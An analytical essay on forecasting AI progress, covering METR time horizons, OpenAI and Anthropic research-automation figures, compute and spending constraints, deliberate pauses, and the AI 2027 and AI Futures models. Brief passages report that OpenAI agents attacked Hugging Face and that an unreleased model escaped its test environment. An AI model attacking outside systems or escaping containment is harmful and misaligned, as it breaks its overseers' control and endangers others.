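Another part of the gap may come from measuring task length by different people's working times. METR times people who know the field but not the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the exact area might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September post describes task length only as the time "a human" would take. If its estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, converting them to METR's scale could shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. If they refer to newcomers, the full gaps remain.

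### Is the gap growing?

A shorter time horizon on real tasks doesn't by itself imply slower growth. If agents' horizon on real tasks were always a 33rd of their benchmark horizon, both would double equally often. The real-task horizon would be five doublings behind, which is 20 months at four months per doubling. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents would have been about as good at real tasks as the best models of early 2025 were at METR's tasks. That lag would delay AI that can do most AI research, but the curve would have the same shape.

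Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so his evidence for a growing gap comes only from OpenAI's data.

Four months is a very short test. At METR's pace we would expect about one doubling, and errors in an 80% horizon can easily be that large. OpenAI also tightened security around its research systems in July and August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which may have made some of the agents' work harder for reasons unrelated to their ability. Naam adds that OpenAI updated its methods between its two reports, so comparing the September and November charts could be misleading.

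The 50% horizon gives weaker support for a growing gap. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 3.4 in seven months, compared with 2.6 in the estimate above from OpenAI's data. The gap would have grown by less than a third, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error. Naam's evidence supports the claim that benchmark horizons overstate present ability much more strongly than the claim that growth on real tasks is slow.

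### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The company says its staff increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar trend among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That share would also rise if people made more requests of every kind, but an increase this large suggests they have become more ambitious.

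Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of the change in what researchers delegate to agents. But if tasks of the same length have also become vaguer or harder, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved.

The bias could also run the other way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents. This effect could be large because success varies so much between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

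| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

If half of the requests were for monitoring and half for code of the last kind, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the requests, their success rate would rise to about 66%, even though the agents had not improved.

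OpenAI's September post gives some evidence of such a shift. From January to August, the use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. OpenAI measured this growth by the amount of text the agents produced, for tasks of all lengths, so we can't subtract its effect from the success rates. But part of the rise from 23% to 46% probably came from easier work. To separate that part from improvement in the agents, OpenAI would have to run old and new agents on the same sample of requests.

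### Much more agent work, slightly faster progress

OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than the agents' success rates. By October, agents put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase since the spring. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, 62% more than in September.

So far, this has had little visible effect on how fast OpenAI's models improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI measures for the public frontier since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the two indices use different tests, so the true difference could be zero. Even a 17% difference would be far smaller than the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

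The effect may arrive later, since agents that help with research in October can only improve models released afterwards. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that agents can't do will slow down the rest.

A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation also suggests moderate gains. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The total benefit is larger if the team would still have weaker agents after losing the best ones. Even so, 1.7 is far below the factors of four and 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The question was hypothetical, but unlike an emoji poll about productivity, it made people weigh agents against something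 they value.

### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested a few open-ended tasks alongside the usual kind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's researchers reported a similar weakness, telling the company that agents have poor research judgment and often produce sloppy work that needs close checking.

Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is the model's 50% horizon, that is 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated above from OpenAI's own requests. But this comparison relies on a second-hand figure, and on human times that METR and OpenAI estimated differently.

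Newsroom America gives a reason why progress on the two kinds of work might diverge. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell success from failure, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If this is the main obstacle, progress on checkable tasks could keep accelerating while judgment improves slowly.

METR's results don't show how slowly models are improving at evaluation design, though. A model could go from terrible designs to nearly useful ones while the count of useful designs stayed at zero. To measure growth, METR would need to grade the designs on a finer scale and compare results from several generations of models.

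There are early signs that AI is contributing ideas as well as labour. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. These are recollections from a few interviews, so they don't show how quickly AI's contribution is growing.

### The share of research that Claude leads

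Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has risen much faster than any of OpenAI's success rates. The index estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic's index has an advantage over OpenAI's data because it covers all of the company's research work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI counts successes only among the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If staff gave Claude only easy tasks, a success rate like OpenAI's could be high, but Claude's share of all the work would stay low.

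Its main weakness is that the ratings come partly from Claude. If the ratings are too generous by a constant proportion, the true share is lower but grows just as fast. If newer versions of Claude rate Claude's work more generously than older ones did, the growth itself is exaggerated.

Even if the ratings were perfect, the jump from 1% to 26% would not show that ability is accelerating. Suppose research tasks vary in difficulty along a bell curve and Claude leads every task below a certain difficulty. If that threshold rises at a steady pace, the share of tasks Claude leads grows slowly at first, then faster as the threshold nears the middle of the curve, where tasks are most common. If the share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, it would reach about 85% in the next six. Growth would then slow because few tasks remained, even though ability had improved at the same pace throughout.

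A large share also speeds up research less than we might expect. By the formula given earlier for partial automation, if work that used to take 26% of staff time now took none, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The full effect may be larger, because Claude can also save time on tasks it doesn't lead. But people still have to supervise the work it leads, which reduces the saving.

Working time is also an imperfect guide to how much of a project's value Claude contributes. If Claude did all the engineering in a project but drew conclusions that experts rejected, a measure weighted by working time, like Anthropic's, could still count most of the project as automated.

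## What could slow progress in 2027 and 2028?

A deliberate decision by companies or governments could slow AI progress sooner than anything else. Companies delayed training several times in 2026, though each delay lasted only weeks. Shortages of money, chips or power are more likely to matter from late 2028, because companies have already ordered much of the computing power they will use in 2027. Current training methods could become too expensive to extend within two years, but capability measures to late 2026 show no sign of that.

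### From slower compute to a slower time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how METR's time horizon would respond if computing power grew more slowly. They first assume that the horizon $H$ depends only on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$. If $g$ stands for a growth rate, then

$$g_H = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A).$$

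The number $\varepsilon$, estimated at about 0.45, measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. At that value, ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They then assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. This gives the standard research equation introduced earlier, with experimental compute $E$ as the only kind of research effort. After a while, efficiency grows at the rate

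$$g_A = r\,g_E,$$

where the returns to research, $r$, are about 0.95 for OpenAI. Finally, they assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute $K$, so both grow as fast as the total:

$$g_H = \varepsilon(1+r)\,g_K \approx 0.89\,g_K.$$

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. The effect is this large because when a company gets fewer new chips, its training runs grow more slowly and its algorithms improve more slowly.

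The table applies this rule to a horizon that doubles every four months while compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the rate in the Google DeepMind figures.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75-fold | 4 months | 64-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.8 months | 32-fold |
| 2-fold | 7.6 months | 9-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 13 months | 3.6-fold |

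To check whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic chart, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line that flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, $\varepsilon$ falls as models grow, and a compute slowdown delays progress more. In that forecast, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

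### Where the seven-year delay comes from

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. They forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% success will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they forecast that it will arrive seven years later than it would on the simple trend.

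These delays are roughly what we would get if the horizon's growth rate fell to a quarter of its old value at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would then take four years instead of one, making it three years late, and one due in mid-2030 would be seven and a half years late. The delay therefore depends on how far the horizon gets before compute slows.

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the horizon would double every seven months until then. On that trend, it would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to about eight hours in April 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, the 50% horizon reaches one working month in mid-2027, and the 80% horizon, if it is a fifth as long, does so in early 2028. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay one-month tasks at 80% success by less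 than a year, and the seven-year delay would apply to tasks of about eight working years.

The model's most important assumption for the period after 2028 is that compute is the only input to research. Under this assumption, no number of AIs doing research can make up for a shortage of chips, so the model rules out self-sustaining software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable. Including human researchers as a second input changes the result little. If compute growth halved while staff kept growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AIs doing research could grow much faster than human staff, and the evidence on whether they can replace experiments is weak, as discussed earlier.

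The rule may also be too rigid in the short run. The horizon's growth rate rose sharply in 2024, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's later acceleration. If better methods can speed up progress without extra compute, they could offset a compute slowdown for a while.

### How long can spending keep growing?

Figures from late 2026 are a better guide to compute than a projection from 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*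 (2026). That is about 1.6 times the 2026 plans, or somewhat less if the bank counts more than these four companies.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their profits. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value the day after most of them reported their results. John Belton, a portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026), said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

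Borrowing can probably cover the gap in 2027. Bank of America's estimate implies that spending will exceed cash from operations by $163 billion, and five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The gap could be much larger in 2028. If spending grew another 1.6-fold and cash from operations grew by 20%, about as fast as big technology companies' profits are growing now, the gap would be around $660 billion.

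AI revenue could close part of this gap. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Those costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the company had about $131 billion on hand before its November IPO (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

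Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If that bill keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be about $107 billion in 2027, which the company can afford, and $430 billion in 2028. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would then need to earn about $780 billion in 2028. That is nearly a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX together earn in a year now. By the end of 2028 it would also have used more than two-thirds of the $807 billion in compute, chips and data centres for which it has signed agreements over the coming decade. (That total is a New York Times tally, reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and some of the agreements are conditional.)

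AI developers have also grown faster than the industry that supplies them, by taking a rising share of its output. Their spending grows 2.5-fold a year, according to the Google DeepMind figures. If they used a third of the industry's new capacity in 2026 and total investment grows 1.6-fold a year, they would need 52% of new capacity in 2027, 81% in 2028 and more than all of it in 2029. If they used a fifth in 2026, their needs would exceed all new capacity in 2030.

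Once their share stops rising, their spending can grow only as fast as the total. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, and spending grows 1.6-fold a year, computing power grows 2.4-fold a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from four months to about six. That would be a clear break in the trend, but progress would still be fast.

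### Chips, memory and power

Supply problems are already causing delays. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside companies delivered computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). Microsoft expects some of that capacity in the first half of 2027. A delay like this pushes a few models back by months but doesn't change how fast compute grows afterwards, unless the delays keep getting longer.

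Shortages can also make compute grow more slowly than spending by raising prices. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects higher memory and storage costs to account for part of the company's extra spending in early 2027. If the price of a complete server rose by 20%, a company that spent 1.6 times as much would get only 1.33 times as many servers.

Power becomes harder to supply as sites grow. Suppose a company trains its largest model at a site that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If training compute grows 3.75-fold a year and the work chips do per watt grows 1.4-fold, the site needs 2.7 gigawatts after one year, 7.2 after two and 19 after three. Companies can spread training over several sites or install their own gas turbines. But power plants and grid connections often take years to build, so construction already under way largely determines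 how much power will be available in 2027.

Because of these lead times, if investors forced companies to cut spending in early 2027, the effect on new models would probably come in 2028, since the companies would still receive chips they had already ordered. A financial crisis in which suppliers failed or buyers cancelled orders could slow compute growth sooner. Without such a crisis, a compute slowdown is unlikely to cause a large break in the trend before the second half of 2028.

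### Why reinforcement learning could get too expensive

Toby Ord, the philosopher who saw a one-off jump in Anthropic's scores, argues that the methods behind recent progress will soon cost too much to extend. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses benchmark data from OpenAI to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from longer reasoning. He finds that using 100 times as much computing power for reasoning gives about the same improvement as using 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

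Such large increases were affordable only because reinforcement learning started small, as Hilton also pointed out. The table shows how much each tenfold increase costs when pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Rise in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
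| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached about 100%. If Ord is right, later gains have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for this effect in a METR chart of cost against task length. He divided the cost of an agent's work by the time the task would take a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs rise with the horizon. The chart covered few models, and he suspects it overstated the cost of OpenAI's models.

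Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, but adds that this decline may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

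Both could be right, because Ord looks at what the best model costs when it is new, and Epoch AI looks at how that cost falls afterwards. If an agent first completes a kind of task at ten times a person's wage and the cost falls fivefold a year, it becomes as cheap as a person after 17 months. If the cost falls tenfold a year, this takes 12 months. If the lag stays the same, the length of task that AI can do as cheaply as a person grows as fast as the time horizon.

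If new models also become more expensive relative to people, the lag grows. If each year their initial hourly cost doubles and the cost of a given capability falls fivefold, the lag gets about five months longer every year. With the horizon doubling every four months, the length of task AI could do affordably would double every 5.7 months. METR's chart wouldn't show this slowdown, since METR gives models enough computing power to reach their best performance, whatever the cost. But AI's contribution to the economy would grow more slowly, and so would the revenue that pays for new chips.

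Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. He read it from a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis, and newer training methods may need much less compute. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a better method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

In an online discussion of his essays, Ord said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, which is consistent with his forecast but suggests that companies found better methods or more money after reinforcement learning stopped being cheap. This mechanism could cause a break within two years, and outsiders would get little warning because companies keep their training methods secret.

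### Running out of things to learn from

Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as chips. A model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so companies have to keep making harder ones. They can probably afford to do this for work that can be checked. Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. If making a task costs roughly as much, 10,000 of them would cost $80 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Current models can also help write new tasks, and METR saw no data bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months.

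Companies can't as easily buy tasks that train research judgment, because the results take too long to grade. A lack of such tasks would probably widen the gap between AI performance on checkable work and on other work without changing the trend in METR's chart of time horizons. It could affect that trend by 2028 if METR adds more tasks that require judgment.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that such tools did not yet exist and that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

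Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

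Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace to give society an extra year or two to prepare. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards first, that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on security was too slow. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei also proposed a federal law requiring tests and audits, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind every company. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed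 flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

So far these delays are too short to count as a trend break. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes it about 21% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference well within METR's measurement error. Growth can then resume at the old rate, or briefly exceed it, because chips and research results keep accumulating during a pause. A temporary pause therefore shifts the trend line down once, much as a one-off jump shifts it up.

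A lasting limit would lengthen the doubling time. If companies took three years to make what would have been two years of progress, the doubling time would rise from four months to six. If they took four years, it would rise to eight months, and the horizon would grow eightfold in two years instead of 64-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, halving the growth of compute would have about the same effect.

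The kind of restriction also matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on compute or automated research from rules requiring longer testing of finished models before release. Only the limits slow capability growth. But METR plots models by release date, so an extra six months of testing would shift its chart down by one and a half doublings even if progress inside the companies didn't slow.

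Competition makes a lasting limit less likely. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. Many people expect Chinese companies to overtake American ones that slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese progress somewhat too. A binding limit could come within two years, but as of early December 2026 the companies had offered proposals and short delays.

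A deliberate slowdown can break a trend just as a technical limit can, because the trend resulted partly from people's choices. Compute grew quickly because companies decided to buy more chips each year. The airspeed record also stalled because of a choice. Anyone who extends a curve fitted to past AI progress assumes that people will keep making similar choices.

Many forecasters leave out deliberate slowing because they want to know what would happen if nobody intervened. Their answers can help someone decide whether to intervene, but they aren't predictions of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if progress is unhindered. If she also sees a 30% chance of a lasting slowdown, which would lower the coder's chance to 20%, her overall forecast should be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

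The possibility of a deliberate slowdown should lower her probability of the fastest scenarios most, unless progress becomes so fast that nobody reacts in time. Companies and governments are more likely to intervene if progress becomes alarmingly fast, and the employees' statement is specifically about automated AI research, the most likely source of super-exponential growth.

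## How far do published forecasts depend on a super-exponential curve?

The AI Futures Project has published its assumptions and code since April 2025, so outsiders can change one setting and see how much the forecast dates change. In its December 2025 model, replacing the super-exponential time horizon curve with an exponential one delays superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) by about seven years under one set of assumptions and by more than ten under another. But for the automated coder, using a steeper exponential removes most of the delay. The forecasts therefore depend on the present doubling time as well as the shape of the curve.

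### Three curves in the AI 2027 model

AI 2027 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do all of an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI down on purpose. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and allowed for three different growth curves.

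Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months (250 hours), while Lifland thought it would need ten working years on METR's scale (20,000 hours). The last two columns show how long after March 2025 each curve reaches those horizons.

| Curve | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | as long as the last | 45% | 50% | December 2028 | April 2031 |
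| Super-exponential | 10% less time | 45% | 40% | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Slower than exponential | 10% more time | 10% | 10% | February 2031 | early 2039 |

The choice between the first two curves moves Jurkovic's date by 16 months and Lifland's by three years. The difference is larger for Lifland because his requirement is 16 doublings away, compared with ten for Jurkovic's, so the doubling times have longer to shrink.

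The full model had a second source of super-exponential growth, the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up research on algorithms. Lifland's central estimate was a speed-up of 8.5 times once superhuman coders arrived. This applied to all three curves, so even the "exponential" case was super-exponential in calendar time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later reported that the first method, with Lifland's central settings, gave January 2027 with the super-exponential curve and September 2028 with the exponential one. With AI speeding up research in both cases, the choice of curve moved the date by only 20 months.

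The second method depended even less on the horizon's shape. It estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to close several gaps between those tasks and real work. Lifland's central estimates were about 18 months for longer tasks and 24 months for the other gaps, such as working without automatic feedback. AI's help with research mattered more here. When a critic ran the method without that help, the median date was four years later.

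Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. He trusted the second more. His overall median, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030. So he considered 2027 plausible, but earlier than he expected.

### titotal's critique

The critic was a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and published a long review of the model in June 2025. One of the main objections was that "super-exponential" describes countless curves, and AI 2027 gave little reason for choosing this one. With the central settings, the 80% horizon after $t$ months is

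$$H(t) = 15\text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6}.$$

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. For 2030, titotal found that the formula gives a complex number, which can't be a length of time. The first version of the model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, although with a 5% reduction the horizon would not become infinite until September 2032.

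To show how little the data restrict the choice of curve, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's results. Both had three parameters and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This should have greatly delayed superhuman coders, but the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date and 2035 as the median. This happened because the curve completes the about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes in the first 44 of its 45 months. It then goes from 15 minutes to ten working years in less than four weeks.

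The model also matched the past poorly when titotal ran it backwards. The super-exponential curve with central settings missed METR's earlier measurements. The formula for AI's help with research gave factors below one for earlier years, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down. Lifland and Jurkovic had never believed that, and the result pointed to a mistake in the code.

### What the authors changed

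The mistake was in how the model interpolated AI's contribution to algorithmic research between 2025 and the arrival of superhuman coders. For example, AI might make this research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Lifland had meant only the part of this multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which made research 3.06 times as fast at that point. Correcting this moved the median forecast about nine months later.

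The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. The changes prompted by both critiques, along with a few smaller fixes, moved Lifland's median with the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Most of this delay had little to do with the shape of the horizon curve. A revision dated May 2025 had already made the median 18 months later. According to AI 2027's own breakdown, 13 of those months came from better modeling of how ideas get harder to find, and five came from changing when super-exponential growth could begin. In the revised version, the horizon is super-exponential from the start in 25% of simulations, and the chance that it has become super-exponential rises as tasks get longer. By titotal's count, it eventually becomes super-exponential in about 90%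 of simulations.

The forecasters replied to the nanosecond test that the doubling time depends on the horizon already reached, not on the calendar date. A curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds should therefore have much slower early doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

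This answers the test well, but it doesn't make the forecast better supported. Once a forecaster has chosen the length of the next doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink, those two numbers determine when the horizon becomes infinite. METR's data give some information about the first number, but the second came from Lifland's and Jurkovic's judgment. The measured horizon of 15 minutes doesn't affect that date unless it changes one of the two numbers.

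After the coding mistake was fixed, the super-exponential curve fitted METR's older results much better, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The authors admit that this was partly luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing. They also give little weight to the oldest results, which come from a different kind of task. The improved fit shows that a super-exponential curve is compatible with past results, but it is weak evidence that growth was super-exponential.

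Despite the critique, the forecasters decided that the 45% weight on the super-exponential curve had been too low, for the conceptual reasons discussed earlier. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the original forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### How the AI Futures model uses *d*

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced both methods. It uses a doubling-difficulty parameter, $d$, instead of a choice among three curves. Each doubling of the horizon needs $d$ times as much growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale, as the one before. The parameter can take a range of values, with a median of 0.92.

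The table shows the total growth needed, counting the first doubling as 1.

| Doublings of the horizon | $d$ = 1 | $d$ = 0.92 | $d$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| Infinitely many | never | 12.5 | 6.7 |

A $d$ of 0.92 cuts the growth needed by 15% over five doublings and by half over 20. So $d$ matters much less to a forecaster who thinks AI can replace a company's coders once it has a one-month horizon than to one who thinks it needs a horizon of a century.

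The model converts these amounts into dates by calculating how fast effective compute will grow, which depends on chips, staff and how much AI helps with research. A reader on the forum LessWrong changed only $d$ and recorded the model's predicted date for superintelligence.

| Other settings | $d$ | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.92 | July 2034 |
| Default | 1 | after 2045 |
| Chosen to match a 2027 scenario | 0.85 | December 2027 |
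| Chosen to match a 2027 scenario | 1 | November 2034 |

The date is probably so sensitive because growth in compute and staff also slows over time in the model. If $d$ is below 1, AI can reach the coding milestone while both are still growing quickly, and then help with the rest of the research. More of the work falls in the slow years when $d$ equals 1, and AI's help arrives later. A small change in the shape of the horizon curve can therefore determine whether AI starts to speed up AI research before growth in compute slows.

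METR points out in its note on the horizon that there is little data on $d$. Lifland rejected a $d$ of 0.7 partly because it fitted earlier results poorly, but the remaining range includes both 0.85 and 1, and the forecasts within it differ by many years.

The curve's shape matters less if the horizon is already doubling quickly. When Daniel Kokotajlo changed the horizon's growth to a pure exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the forecast became 2030. A fast exponential can reach a given horizon sooner than a super-exponential curve that starts slowly. Twelve doublings at four months each take 48 months. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, 12 doublings take about 55 months.

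Other assumptions can matter as much as the curve. With Lifland's central settings and a super-exponential horizon in both models, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the first AI 2027 method. The AI Futures Project divided the delay roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
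| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute needed for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how the horizon grows | 1 year |

The new model also gives a lower probability that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. It tests whether better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, would be enough on its own to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. With the new central settings, each would take about 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, growth in compute can still bring superintelligence fairly quickly, but without a self-sustaining loop in research taste.

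In this model, a super-exponential horizon can make the automated coder arrive early without guaranteeing super-exponential growth afterwards. A forecaster can set $d$ to either 0.92 or 1, whether or not they expect AI research to explode once AI does all of it.

### How the forecasts have moved

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. The table gives their overall medians, which combine their judgment with the model's results.

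| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

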